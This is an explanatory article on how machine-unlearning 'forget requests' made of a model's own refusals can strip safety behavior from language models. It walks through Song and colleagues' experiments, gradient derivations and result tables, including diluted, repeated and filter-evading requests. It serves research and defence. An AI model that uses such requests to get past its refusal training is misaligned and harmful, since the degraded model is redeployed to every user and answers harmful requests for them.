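# Unlearning requests that erase refusal and safety behavior in language models

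## What is a forget request, and how could one target a model's refusals?

Machine unlearning techniques change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. They are mainly used when someone wants their data removed from a model and the provider wants to comply without training a new model from scratch. The provider is the organisation that holds the model's weights and decides which deletions to carry out. In a forget request, someone asks the provider to make its model forget particular texts, data or a concept.

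A typical forget request concerns something the provider never wanted in the model, such as a private address or the full text of a novel. But providers also train some behavior into a model on purpose, such as refusing to help with crime and violence. A standard unlearning algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two, so if the material to forget consists of the model's own refusals, the model may begin to answer harmful requests that it used to turn down. In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Song, Kim and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST report what they believe to be the first experiments of this kind on language models.

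### How models learn to refuse

A large language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the Internet, and some of that text explains how to do harm. Providers therefore add safety training, which uses fine-tuning and preference training to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For safety, that set includes refusal demonstrations, which pair harmful requests with refusals. In Song and colleagues' example, somebody asks how to make a bomb and the reply is "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request."

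Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and adjusts the weights to make the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs directly. An unlearning algorithm can also use DPO, with the texts to be forgotten as the rejected responses.

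In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier attacks on language models that safety fine-tuning mostly hides dangerous knowledge rather than deleting it. A model that loses its refusals may well be able to share that knowledge.

### What unlearning should do

The term goes back to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly", as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Formally, unlearning is an operator. It takes a model and a forget set, meaning the examples that the algorithm must make the model forget, and returns a changed model. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, D − F for everything else, and θ for the weights that came out of training on D. The goal is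 then

Unlearn(θ, F) ≈ Train(D − F)

or in words, a model close to the one that training without the forget set would have produced.

Exact unlearning means retraining without the deleted data, or using a procedure that gives the same result. Training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the misuse of the word "unlearning", therefore define exactness as producing the same probability distribution over finished models as retraining does. Retraining from scratch meets this definition, but it is too expensive to repeat each time a person wants a phone number removed. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4 took 90 days on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost about $78.4 million.

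Approximate unlearning is the affordable substitute, a short further training run meant to imitate exact unlearning at low cost. A common way to say how good the imitation has to be uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = δ = 0 the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

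That is the definition. Practice is looser. The usual algorithm, in the form that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, looks for weights that minimise

forget loss on the forget set + λ × retain loss on the retain set

where the retain set holds examples of behavior that should stay, and λ sets how much they count. Nothing in this expression mentions the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues complain that many evaluations declare success once a model stops giving the forgotten answer, with no comparison to retraining at all, and Shankar and colleagues found no method in the three families they reviewed that matches a retrained model.

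Triantafillou and colleagues separate two goals that are both called "unlearning". One is to undo the effect of training on particular examples, which they call untraining. The other is to remove the whole behavior that those examples illustrate. If safety training used 10,000 refusal demonstrations and a forget request names 500 of them, retraining on the other 9,500 would almost certainly produce a model that still refuses. By the formal definition, the correct response to the request is therefore to change very little. A model that stops refusing altogether has lost far more than the request named. That damage comes from approximate algorithms that generalise beyond their forget set rather than from deletion itself.

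The retain set should limit this kind of spillover, but only for the kinds of text it represents. Encyclopedia articles, for example, help preserve encyclopedic prose but do little to preserve refusals. Spillover can be large even for ordinary copyright requests. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) had six models unlearn 50 songs and books each, using a standard text-search method to pick the forget set. On average, the number of passages the models could recite fell by 21.4% for the requested works and by 23.4% for works outside the requests.

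### Why people ask, and how a request becomes a forget set

Privacy law is the oldest reason for forget requests. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the erasure of their personal data. Supervisory authorities can also order deletion on their own initiative if the data was processed unlawfully, though Velli (2024) notes that deletion may be technically complex for AI models. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* discusses the newer problem of inaccurate personal data that an AI system itself produces. Italy's authority suspended ChatGPT over data-protection concerns in 2023, and OpenAI then added ways for users to request erasure. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the company challenged the fine in court and won, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

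Providers face pressure over copyright too, and authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Providers may also want to correct false statements, or to remove knowledge that would help somebody build a biological or chemical weapon. Removing weapons knowledge is itself a safety measure, and some methods called unlearning teach the model to decline questions about the forgotten topic. A provider might therefore use unlearning to add refusals and later remove them by carrying out a bad request.

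Before a model can unlearn something, somebody has to turn the request into a forget set, the texts that the unlearning algorithm will work on. A person who wants a model to stop reciting a song rarely knows which training texts it learned the words from. Jha and colleagues searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents; elsewhere on the web, the lyrics appear in a computer program and a sandwich review. The choice of texts determines both what the model forgets and what else breaks. Xu and colleagues divide the work among a requester, an authorising party who approves the request and an operator who carries it out, though one party may hold several of these roles. They also want each request to state its target, the authority behind it and its granularity, which can range from a single record to an entire domain.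 The risk to refusals is greatest when the requester supplies the forget set and the other two roles are a formality.

### A user who can only ask

Song and colleagues study a user who can only send prompts, read the replies and submit texts for forgetting. The user has no access to the model's weights, internal probabilities or training loss, and does not know which unlearning algorithm the provider runs or what checks come before it. The user does know that providers have to honour requests to remove private data, false information and copyrighted text. The provider gathers the submitted texts, runs its algorithm and redeploys the changed model. Everyone on the service then gets that model, so a loss of refusals also affects people who never filed a request.

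Earlier work on the misuse of unlearning dealt mostly with image models, and much of it assumed that the attacker had already planted something in the training data. The attack described here needs no such preparation. When the model is closed, Li and colleagues also limit their attacker to submitting forget requests and querying the model, but that attacker targets the model's knowledge of people, brands or groups rather than its refusals. Their provider also has less discretion, because it must accept every legitimate request about material the user has authority over.

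Song and colleagues consider two sorts of provider. The first accepts every request without inspection. They call this the worst case, but think it plausible in an organisation that runs a private model for trusted staff. The second practises screening, which means checking a forget request before changing any weights. With a large user base, those checks would have to be automatic, so the experiments use classifiers that accept a text if they find personal data, fake news or copyrighted prose in it. These classifiers don't check whether the text also contains something the model should keep. Both providers are assumptions, and Song and colleagues say that little is known about how real companies handle these requests.

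### What such a request can aim at

There are three possible targets:

- refusals that the model itself produced when it declined harmful requests;
- the data used in safety training, such as HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses;
- a concept such as harmlessness, which names a behavior and no particular text.

Refusal forgetting is unlearning whose forget set consists of refusals. Song and colleagues tried both the model's own refusals and the safe responses in HH-RLHF, and found the model's own refusals the more damaging. (Whether the forget set has to be real training data is a separate matter; the model's own replies need never have been in it.)

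A concept is the least precise target, because someone must still turn it into examples. Yoon and colleagues note that even "forget harmful behavior" leaves open whether a model should lose only step-by-step weapons instructions or much of its chemistry knowledge as well. "Forget harmlessness" is no clearer. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) chose the concepts "safety" and "cybersecurity" and represented each by a model's refusals to prompts on that subject. In practice, their concept target was therefore a set of refusals on one topic. They wanted a way for a model's owner to relax refusals with few resources where a use calls for it, as in a medical chatbot that has to give medical advice, and did not intend it as an attack.

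### Two ways to count the damage

The harmfulness score is the percentage of a model's responses that a classifier marks unsafe when the model is given a fixed set of harmful requests. Song and colleagues use Meta's LLaMA-Guard classifier and two sets of requests, HEx-PHI (300 requests) and LLM-LAT (4,948). Their LLaMA model already scored 7.3 on HEx-PHI before any unlearning, which is about 22 unsafe responses out of 300.

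The refusal rate is the percentage of test prompts that the model declines. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, expresses it as the average score across prompts, where a response scores 1 if it contains a refusal and 0 if it does not. The hard part is deciding what counts as a refusal. Mushtaq and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge this using written rules. Under those rules, a change of subject or a harmless answer to a harmful question counts as a refusal, but a full answer labelled "for educational purposes" does not. For prompts about bias and toxicity, they instead asked the judge whether the response was biased or toxic. Refusal rates before unlearning also vary by topic. Their Mistral model initially declined 67% of the cybersecurity prompts but only 28% of the privacy prompts.

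A reply that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. A harmfulness score can rise because the model now gives useful harmful answers, or because the model has broken and the classifier marks its gibberish as unsafe. Song and colleagues print a reply that repeats the word "as" over and over, which LLaMA-Guard flagged. The problem appeared with gradient ascent, an algorithm that raises the model's error on the forget set. They read the flagged replies in the affected runs by hand and found that 13.5% to 95.1% were broken, depending on the model and the forget set, and they left those runs out of their comparisons. If half of the flagged replies are broken, a score of 40 means only 20 readable flagged replies per hundred requests.

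A readable answer can still be useless. Mushtaq and colleagues show an unlearned model answering a request for weapon instructions but confusing the weapon with nail polish remover. Refusal rates can also be hard to interpret. Before one of their unlearning runs, a Qwen model warned against putting a fork in a wall socket. Afterward, it answered the same question with the text of a web server's "403 Forbidden" page. They treated such replies as refusals in the form of code and switched to a stronger form of training for that model.

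## How does an unlearning algorithm turn forgotten refusals into harmful answers?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a request, and these probabilities add up to 1. If an unlearning algorithm makes a refusal less likely, other replies must become more likely. A forget set full of refusals doesn't specify which ones, so the model mostly gives replies that were already the next most likely. If the model was already able to answer a harmful request, its new reply is often the harmful answer.

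Song and colleagues tried four update rules on refusals: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO), DPO and task-vector subtraction. All four lower the refusal's probability, but they differ in how strongly they lower it and when they stop.

In the formulas, θ stands for the model's weights, as before, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The step size η sets how far the weights move in each update. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest.

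### Gradient ascent is safety training with the sign reversed

Supervised safety training takes a refusal demonstration and lowers the loss −log p(y | x). This loss is zero when the model is certain to give that refusal, and it grows without limit as the refusal becomes unlikely. One training step is

θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(y | x)

Gradient ascent raises the same loss on the same demonstration:

θ ← θ − η ∇ log p(y | x)

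Gradient ascent differs from ordinary training only in the sign of the update. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an approximate way to revert the original training.

Gradient ascent doesn't exactly reverse safety training, because the safety training updates started from different weights and were mixed with updates from many other examples. The ascent updates also get stronger as the refusal becomes less likely, whereas the safety training updates weaken as the refusal approaches certainty.

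### A toy model with three outputs

What follows is a toy, with invented probabilities and no language in it. There is one harmful request and there are three possible outputs: refuse (0.95), comply (0.04) and gibberish (0.01). Each output has a raw score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(output) = e^z(output) / sum of e^z over all three outputs

The three logits are free, meaning that each can move without dragging the others along. Working out the gradient of −log p(refuse) gives the changes in one ascent step:

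- refuse: −η × (1 − p(refuse))
- comply: +η × p(comply)
- gibberish: +η × p(gibberish)

The refusal's score falls, and the other two scores rise in proportion to their current probabilities. In the first step, the score for comply rises four times as much as the score for gibberish. The table below shows the probabilities with η = 5, a large value that keeps the table short.

| Ascent steps | Refuse | Comply | Gibberish |
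|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 11.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 88.7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.96% | 0.04% |

Compliance becomes the most likely response because it started in second place and its lead over gibberish compounds, even though nothing in the update specifically favours it. Each step widens the gap between the comply and gibberish logits by η × (p(comply) − p(gibberish)), which is positive as long as comply is ahead. Smaller steps would make the table longer, but compliance would still end up most likely.

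If a model starts with a 95% probability of refusing, unlearning changes that probability little in the first two steps because the push on the refusal's logit is proportional to 1 − p(refuse). That factor is only 0.05 at the start, but it grows as refusal becomes less likely, reaching 0.33 by the fourth step and 0.91 by the fifth.

The toy also reproduces two results from research on training with penalties. *e3* (2025), a paper on teaching models to reason, proves that penalising a very likely action spreads probability over the alternatives when all of them are unlikely. In the toy, both alternatives gain during the first three steps. When the penalty instead falls on an output that is already unlikely, nearly all the probability moves to the output that is currently most likely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. In the toy's last step, gibberish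 drops from 2.5% to 0.04% even though the penalty doesn't target it. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same kind of step-by-step analysis to the fine-tuning of language models.

If the starting values are swapped, so that gibberish has 0.04 and comply has 0.01, the same arithmetic replaces the refusal with 99.96% gibberish. Forgetting refusals therefore produces harmful answers when a harmful answer is the most likely response after refusal.

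### Why long ascent runs can end in gibberish

After five steps, the toy model's probability of refusing is practically zero, but the updates continue. Each one lowers the refusal logit by about 5 and raises the comply logit by about 5, so the loss grows by about 10 per step without limit. With free logits, this is harmless because the probabilities have settled and only the logits keep changing.

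A real network's logits can't be adjusted independently, because the same weights that produce "I can't assist" also produce grammar, spelling and every other answer. To keep pushing the refusal down, the algorithm has to keep changing those weights. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. For a simple softmax classifier, they show that the ascent gradient on an already forgotten example hardly shrinks, so the model can drift from its starting point at a constant rate.

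They saw the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had to forget 1% of a set of invented author biographies. Forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then got much worse. In their longer runs, the model ended up writing gibberish. A provider could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop.

With refusals, the damage can be much narrower. The reply that breaks down into repeating "as" starts with "I", like many refusals. Song and colleagues saw such broken replies only after harmful requests. When Microsoft's Phi model unlearned its refusals through gradient ascent, its average score on general benchmarks fell only from 59.4 to 59.1.

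Their likely explanation is that ascent erased the forget set more thoroughly than the other algorithms did, and that its loss is unstable because it rewards any increase in error. By their measure, LLaMA kept 2.8% of its original familiarity with the refusals after ascent, against 8% to 17% under the other three. A model in this state may malfunction where it would normally refuse. That fits the pattern, although they did not test the cause separately. Since a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, one strange token can also make the next one stranger. In the toy example, this means gibberish has moved into second place for those requests.

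### NPO eases off as the refusal fades

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to prevent collapse. Let r be the refusal's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, so that r starts at 1 and falls as forgetting proceeds. For each refusal, NPO minimises

(2/b) × log(1 + r^b)

where b is a positive number called the inverse temperature. The gradient follows from the chain rule:

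∇ loss = (2/b) × b r^(b−1) ∇r / (1 + r^b) = [2r^b / (1 + r^b)] × (∇r / r)

The last factor, ∇r / r, equals ∇ log r. Because the original probability is a constant, this is the same as ∇ log p(y | x), the gradient used in ascent. The NPO step is therefore

θ ← θ − η × W × ∇ log p(y | x), with W = 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

So NPO is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight W, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the refusal disappears.

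| r (share of original probability left) | W at b = 1 | W at b = 0.5 | W at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Because r refers to the whole refusal, the weights in the last column slow training more than they may seem to. If a refusal has 20 tokens and each becomes half as likely, r falls to about one millionth. The weight is then 0.4 at b = 0.1, but about 0.000002 at b = 1, where training on that refusal has nearly stopped. As b approaches zero, W approaches 1 at every r and NPO becomes plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified classifier, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

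In the toy example, the brake doesn't save the refusal. With b = 1 and the same step size, five NPO steps leave refuse at 1.8%, comply at 97.0% and gibberish at 1.2%. A sixth step lowers refuse only to 1.2%, whereas a sixth ascent step would push it below one in a billion. The brake takes effect once the refusal has mostly gone, and by then compliance has replaced it. NPO does protect the model's ability to write, which helps when the request is honest but also makes a bad request more likely to leave readable harmful answers behind. Mushtaq and colleagues chose NPO for forgetting refusals because it holds up well against collapse.

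### DPO with the refusal as the rejected answer

To make a model forget refusals with DPO, a provider uses the refusal as the rejected text and some other text as the chosen text. Song and colleagues chose Wikipedia text, so neither text in the pair contains a harmful answer.

Write r₋ for the refusal's ratio of current to original probability and r₊ for the same ratio of the chosen text. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the loss is

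−(1/b) × log σ(b log r₊ − b log r₋)

and its gradient is

w × [∇ log p(refusal) − ∇ log p(chosen)], with w = r₋^b / (r₊^b + r₋^b)

The algorithm steps against this gradient, making the refusal less likely and the chosen text more likely, with equal weight on each. At the start, w is one half. If the chosen text's probability never changed, r₊ would stay at 1 and w would be exactly half of NPO's weight. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by deleting the chosen answer from DPO. If the chosen text becomes ten times likelier while the refusal becomes ten times less likely, then w at b = 1 is about 0.01, against 0.18 for NPO. DPO's updates may therefore weaken earlier than NPO's, because making the chosen text likelier also lowers w.

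An encyclopedia passage makes no sense as a reply to a harmful request, so its initial probability is tiny, and even a thousandfold increase can leave it negligible. Training the model toward this chosen response therefore accounts for little of the probability that the refusal loses, and most of that probability has to go to other responses.

The pull toward the chosen text often fails to protect refusals, even when that text is itself a refusal. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in *Unintentional Unalignment* when they tried to make two chat models refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, they had the model write two replies, then used DPO to favour the better one. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused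 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Although the training involved no unlearning request, making one refusal less likely also made others less likely, including the ones the training was meant to strengthen.

### Subtracting a task vector

The fourth rule contains no ascent loop. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the behavior they want to remove. The difference in weights is the task vector:

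τ = θ(fine-tuned copy) − θ(original)

They then move the original model the other way, by a multiple λ of that difference:

θ(new) = θ(original) − λτ

For refusals, the copy learns to refuse even more, and the subtraction moves the original model in the opposite direction. If the fine-tuning consisted of one small step, then τ = η ∇ log p(y | x), and subtracting λτ would be exactly one ascent step of size λη. With many steps, the two methods differ. The fine-tuning updates shrink as the copy learns the refusals, which helps keep τ small, and the provider subtracts τ only once.

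In the toy example, three training steps toward refusal (again with η = 5) raise its probability from 95% to 97.9%. Subtracting five times the resulting change in logits leaves refusal at 14.8%, compliance at 80.8% and gibberish at 4.3%, so compliance is again the most likely output. Gibberish ends up somewhat more likely than it did under ascent, because the subtraction follows one fixed direction instead of recalculating it as compliance becomes more likely.

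Ilharco and colleagues compared subtraction with ascent for removing toxic writing from GPT-2 Large. Subtraction cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Ascent cut toxic outputs to zero, but it also destroyed the model's ability to predict English, with perplexity above ten billion. Because subtraction keeps the model's language ability intact, a model that loses refusal this way can still write a coherent answer, as it can after NPO.

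### What takes a refusal's place in a real model

The toy example has one refusal, one harmful answer and one kind of gibberish, whereas a real model has many versions of each. The probability lost by one refusal sometimes goes to another with different wording, as in Mushtaq and colleagues' Qwen run with the "403 Forbidden" page. But an update that makes hundreds of refusals less likely also changes weights that other refusals depend on, so reworded refusals tend to become less likely too.

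Research on mathematical reasoning supports the broader claim that suppression can bring out what a model already knows. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model only by penalising its wrong answers. Its first-attempt accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.6% for a method that used both rewards and penalties. As in the toy example, their gradient lowers the penalised token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. They conclude that such training refines what the model knows and doesn't add entirely new behavior.

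The parallel with refusals is close but imperfect. Zhu and colleagues penalised the model's new mistakes in each round, whereas a forget set is fixed. Their loss also uses the probability itself rather than its logarithm, as gradient ascent does, so its gradient fades once a mistake becomes rare. In that respect, their method is more like NPO than gradient ascent.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether a whole training run, and not just a single step, moves toward the runner-up. They collected replies from a finished model and measured whether updates earlier in training had pushed toward those replies. Under NPO, the updates had done so at every checkpoint in two small Llama models that were forgetting invented authors. So NPO can steadily push a model toward replies that its formula doesn't specify.

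Their results for DPO were more mixed. On prompts like those in the training data, the pull on the chosen answer was the main thing moving the model toward its final replies. On related prompts from another dataset, pushing down the rejected answer moved the model away from its final replies early in training and toward them later. These runs were about helpfulness, and no one seems to have made the same measurement for refusals. The explanation from the toy example is therefore better supported for NPO than for DPO.

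Which words gain probability also depends on how the model represents them. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words with related meanings often have related vectors. Razin and colleagues show that in DPO on one-word answers, the words that gain most are those whose vectors line up best with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the difference can line up with unexpected words. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that rose most. The same could happen with refusals, so the second most likely response may not be the one that gains most. Razin and colleagues say that for longer answers it is hard to predict in general where the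 probability will go.

### Pushing refusals down and pulling harmful answers up

Harmful fine-tuning reaches compliance from the other side. It takes a harmful request and a harmful answer, and raises the answer's probability:

θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(harmful answer | x)

In the toy, the first step of each method changes the logits by these multiples of η:

| Output | Safety training (refusal up) | Gradient ascent (refusal down) | Harmful fine-tuning (compliance up) |
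|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| Comply | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.96 |
| Gibberish | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Ascent is the exact mirror image of safety training, row by row. Harmful fine-tuning is a different operation. Its first step closes the gap between refuse and comply about 21 times as fast, and with η = 5 that one step takes comply from 4% to 99.6%. It then slows down, because little remains to learn, while ascent speeds up. (This doesn't make harmful fine-tuning 21 times cheaper. In the toy, compliance is a single output. In practice, it is a long text that somebody has to obtain and train on, and the comparison of costs comes later.)

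Harmful fine-tuning and gradient ascent also differ in the gibberish row. Fine-tuning makes gibberish less likely, along with the refusal, because it raises the probability of one specific answer at the expense of everything else. Ascent makes both gibberish and compliance more likely, and which of them the model produces depends on its existing preferences.

Making a model forget its refusals requires no harmful text, because any harmful content it produces afterward was already in the model. In gradient ascent and NPO, the refusal is the only response in the formula. DPO adds an innocuous passage, and a task vector comes from a copy of the model trained on refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues needed answers from other, unaligned models for their fine-tuning comparison, but for unlearning they needed only prompts and the target model's own refusals.

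Unlearning refusals can therefore bring out only harmful answers that the model is already able to write. Ordinary refusal training leaves many of these, since it mostly hides harmful knowledge rather than removing it. For that reason, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to refusal training. This term uses the same NPO formula, but makes the model safer because the forget set contains harmful answers instead of refusals.

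If a model never learned a dangerous procedure, or has truly lost that knowledge, making it forget its refusals can't supply the missing facts. The model may answer confidently but incorrectly. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because its training examples can teach the model new facts.

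## How much safety is lost when a provider forgets refusals on request?

Song and colleagues tested what happens when two small open models are made to forget refusals, with a provider that carries out every forget request without reading it. Before unlearning, LLaMA-Guard marked 5% of one model's responses to HEx-PHI as unsafe and 7% of the other's. Afterward it marked 25% to 77%, depending on the model and the algorithm, while scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

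The models were Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, with 3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Both had already gone through safety training with fine-tuning and RLHF. To get the forget sets, Song and colleagues gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection, and kept the responses that LLaMA-Guard marked safe. That left 509 responses from LLaMA and 515 from Phi. (The classifier checks for safety rather than refusal, so a few harmless answers that weren't refusals may have slipped in.)

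They ran each of the four algorithms on each forget set, then tested the resulting models on HEx-PHI and LLM-LAT. The test requests come from different collections than the forget sets, so a higher score means the model lost refusals well beyond those it had to forget.

### Scores before and after

The two middle columns show harmfulness scores, where higher is worse. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The last column is the average of the MMLU score and the scores on four other benchmarks.

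| Model and algorithm | HEx-PHI | LLM-LAT | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, original | 7.3 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA, DPO | 61.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 67.0 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| LLaMA, task vector | 32.0 | 14.5 | 60.2 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA, gradient ascent | 42.7 | 45.1 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| Phi, original | 5.0 | 0.4 | 69.4 | 59.4 |
| Phi, DPO | 77.3 | 77.4 | 66.4 | 57.6 |
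| Phi, NPO | 75.7 | 72.7 | 68.6 | 58.5 |
| Phi, task vector | 25.0 | 5.7 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 35.0* | 25.0* | 67.8 | 59.1 |

\* Many of these "unsafe" responses were gibberish.

DPO and NPO did the most damage, and task-vector subtraction did the least. The table doesn't show whether DPO or NPO is worse. On LLaMA, NPO has the higher score on HEx-PHI, and DPO has the higher score on LLM-LAT. HEx-PHI has only 300 requests, so sampling error alone is about 5.5 points either way for a score near 60. Song and colleagues also give only one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs.

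How thoroughly a model forgot its refusals poorly predicts how harmful it became. Subtraction erased the least and did the least harm. Phi kept 9.6% of its original familiarity with the refusals after subtraction, against 0.3% to 0.4% after the other three algorithms. But gradient ascent erased LLaMA's refusals more completely than NPO did, and LLaMA's HEx-PHI score was 24 points lower after gradient ascent than after NPO, which is consistent with the toy model.

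The damage also varied by subject, although harmful responses increased in all ten HEx-PHI categories. Requests about malware consistently drew many harmful answers, while those about hate, harassment and violence drew fewer. Song and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered some subjects better than others. Each category has only 30 requests, so a single response moves its score by 3.3 points, and small differences between categories mean little.

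### What the benchmarks miss

The average score across the five benchmarks never fell by more than 2.4 points. The largest drop on any one benchmark was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where Phi's score fell from 58.7 to 54.6 after DPO. The remaining tests cover reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and fluency (AlpacaEval).

The fluency test adds little evidence of general ability, because it measures how varied the model's two- and three-word sequences are, and random words would score well on it. It also makes up about a quarter of LLaMA's average and barely changes from run to run, which makes the average more stable. But the exam and recall scores held up on their own, so these models did keep most of their general ability.

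None of the five benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a provider that checked only these scores after unlearning would see no problem and redeploy the model.

The same blind spot affected Phi's results after gradient ascent, where 48.6% of the flagged responses were gibberish. If that share holds on both test sets, Phi gave about 18 readable unsafe answers per hundred requests on HEx-PHI and about 13 on LLM-LAT. Those rates are about half the 35 and 25 in the table, but still far above the original 5.0 and 0.4. There is no such warning about LLaMA's gradient ascent run, so its 42.7 needs no adjustment.

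### Smaller, diluted and repeated requests

A user who submits 500 refusals at once is easy to notice, so Song and colleagues tried three less conspicuous versions. They left out gradient ascent because it produced gibberish.

Forget sets with fewer refusals generally did less damage, but sets of 50 still raised harmfulness scores about fivefold on average. A fivefold rise from LLaMA's starting score of 7.3 would give about 37. The average is rough because it combines results from both models, three algorithms, and forget sets of both plain refusals and refusals disguised to get past a filter.

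A provider might also collect many people's requests and unlearn them in one batch. To imitate this, Song and colleagues mixed the refusals with passages from the Harry Potter books, up to ten passages for every refusal. At that ratio, harmfulness still rose 6.2-fold on average.

The effect of dilution on the updates makes this result less surprising. The number of refusals stayed the same while the amount of ordinary text grew. If the algorithm makes the same number of passes through the larger set, each refusal has about one eleventh of its former weight in an update, but there are about eleven times as many updates, so the total push against the refusal is roughly unchanged. In the task-vector run on LLaMA, adding an equal amount of Harry Potter text raised the harmfulness score. Song and colleagues link this to the greater variety of the texts, but the correlation rests on only a few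 forget sets.

The experiments varied size and dilution separately, so they don't cover a large provider that might face 30 refusals among many thousands of unrelated deletions. The ordinary requests also came from one series of novels, whereas a real queue would mix addresses, news stories and song lyrics.

In the third version, LLaMA received successive requests to forget just 30 refusals each, and its harmfulness score tended to rise with each round. Seven rounds total 210 examples, fewer than half of the full forget set. A provider would therefore gain little by limiting the size of each request but not the number of requests.

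With task vectors, the repeated requests also severely damaged the model's overall performance. LLaMA's benchmark average fell from 55.3 to 18.5 after seven rounds, and it was 28.1 in a parallel run with disguised refusals. The harmfulness score also jumped, but Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign of collapse rather than of more harmful answers. They report no similar collapse for DPO or NPO.

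A single subtraction with 509 refusals had left LLaMA's average at exactly 55.3, but seven small ones made it collapse. Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. The toy model from the previous section suggests how this could happen. Its first subtraction lowered refusal from 95% to 14.8%, so the second round starts from 14.8% when it trains a copy toward refusal again. Three training steps then produce a task vector more than eight times as long as the first, and the provider subtracts a multiple of it. In a real network, such a large change could damage everything else that depends on the same weights.

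*Confess What You Know* (2026), a study of badly chosen forget sets, describes a related problem in ordinary unlearning, where texts that a model has barely learned can still produce large gradients that damage abilities it should keep. The same may happen when a model that has already forgotten its refusals receives another unlearning request. This is only a plausible explanation for the collapse, since Song and colleagues don't report the lengths of their successive task vectors.

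### The 193.5-fold increase

The largest increase in harmful responses reported in the paper is 193.5-fold, for Phi on LLM-LAT. Unlearning with DPO raised the harmfulness score from 0.4 to 77.4, and LLaMA-Guard flagged 3,831 of 4,948 responses afterward.

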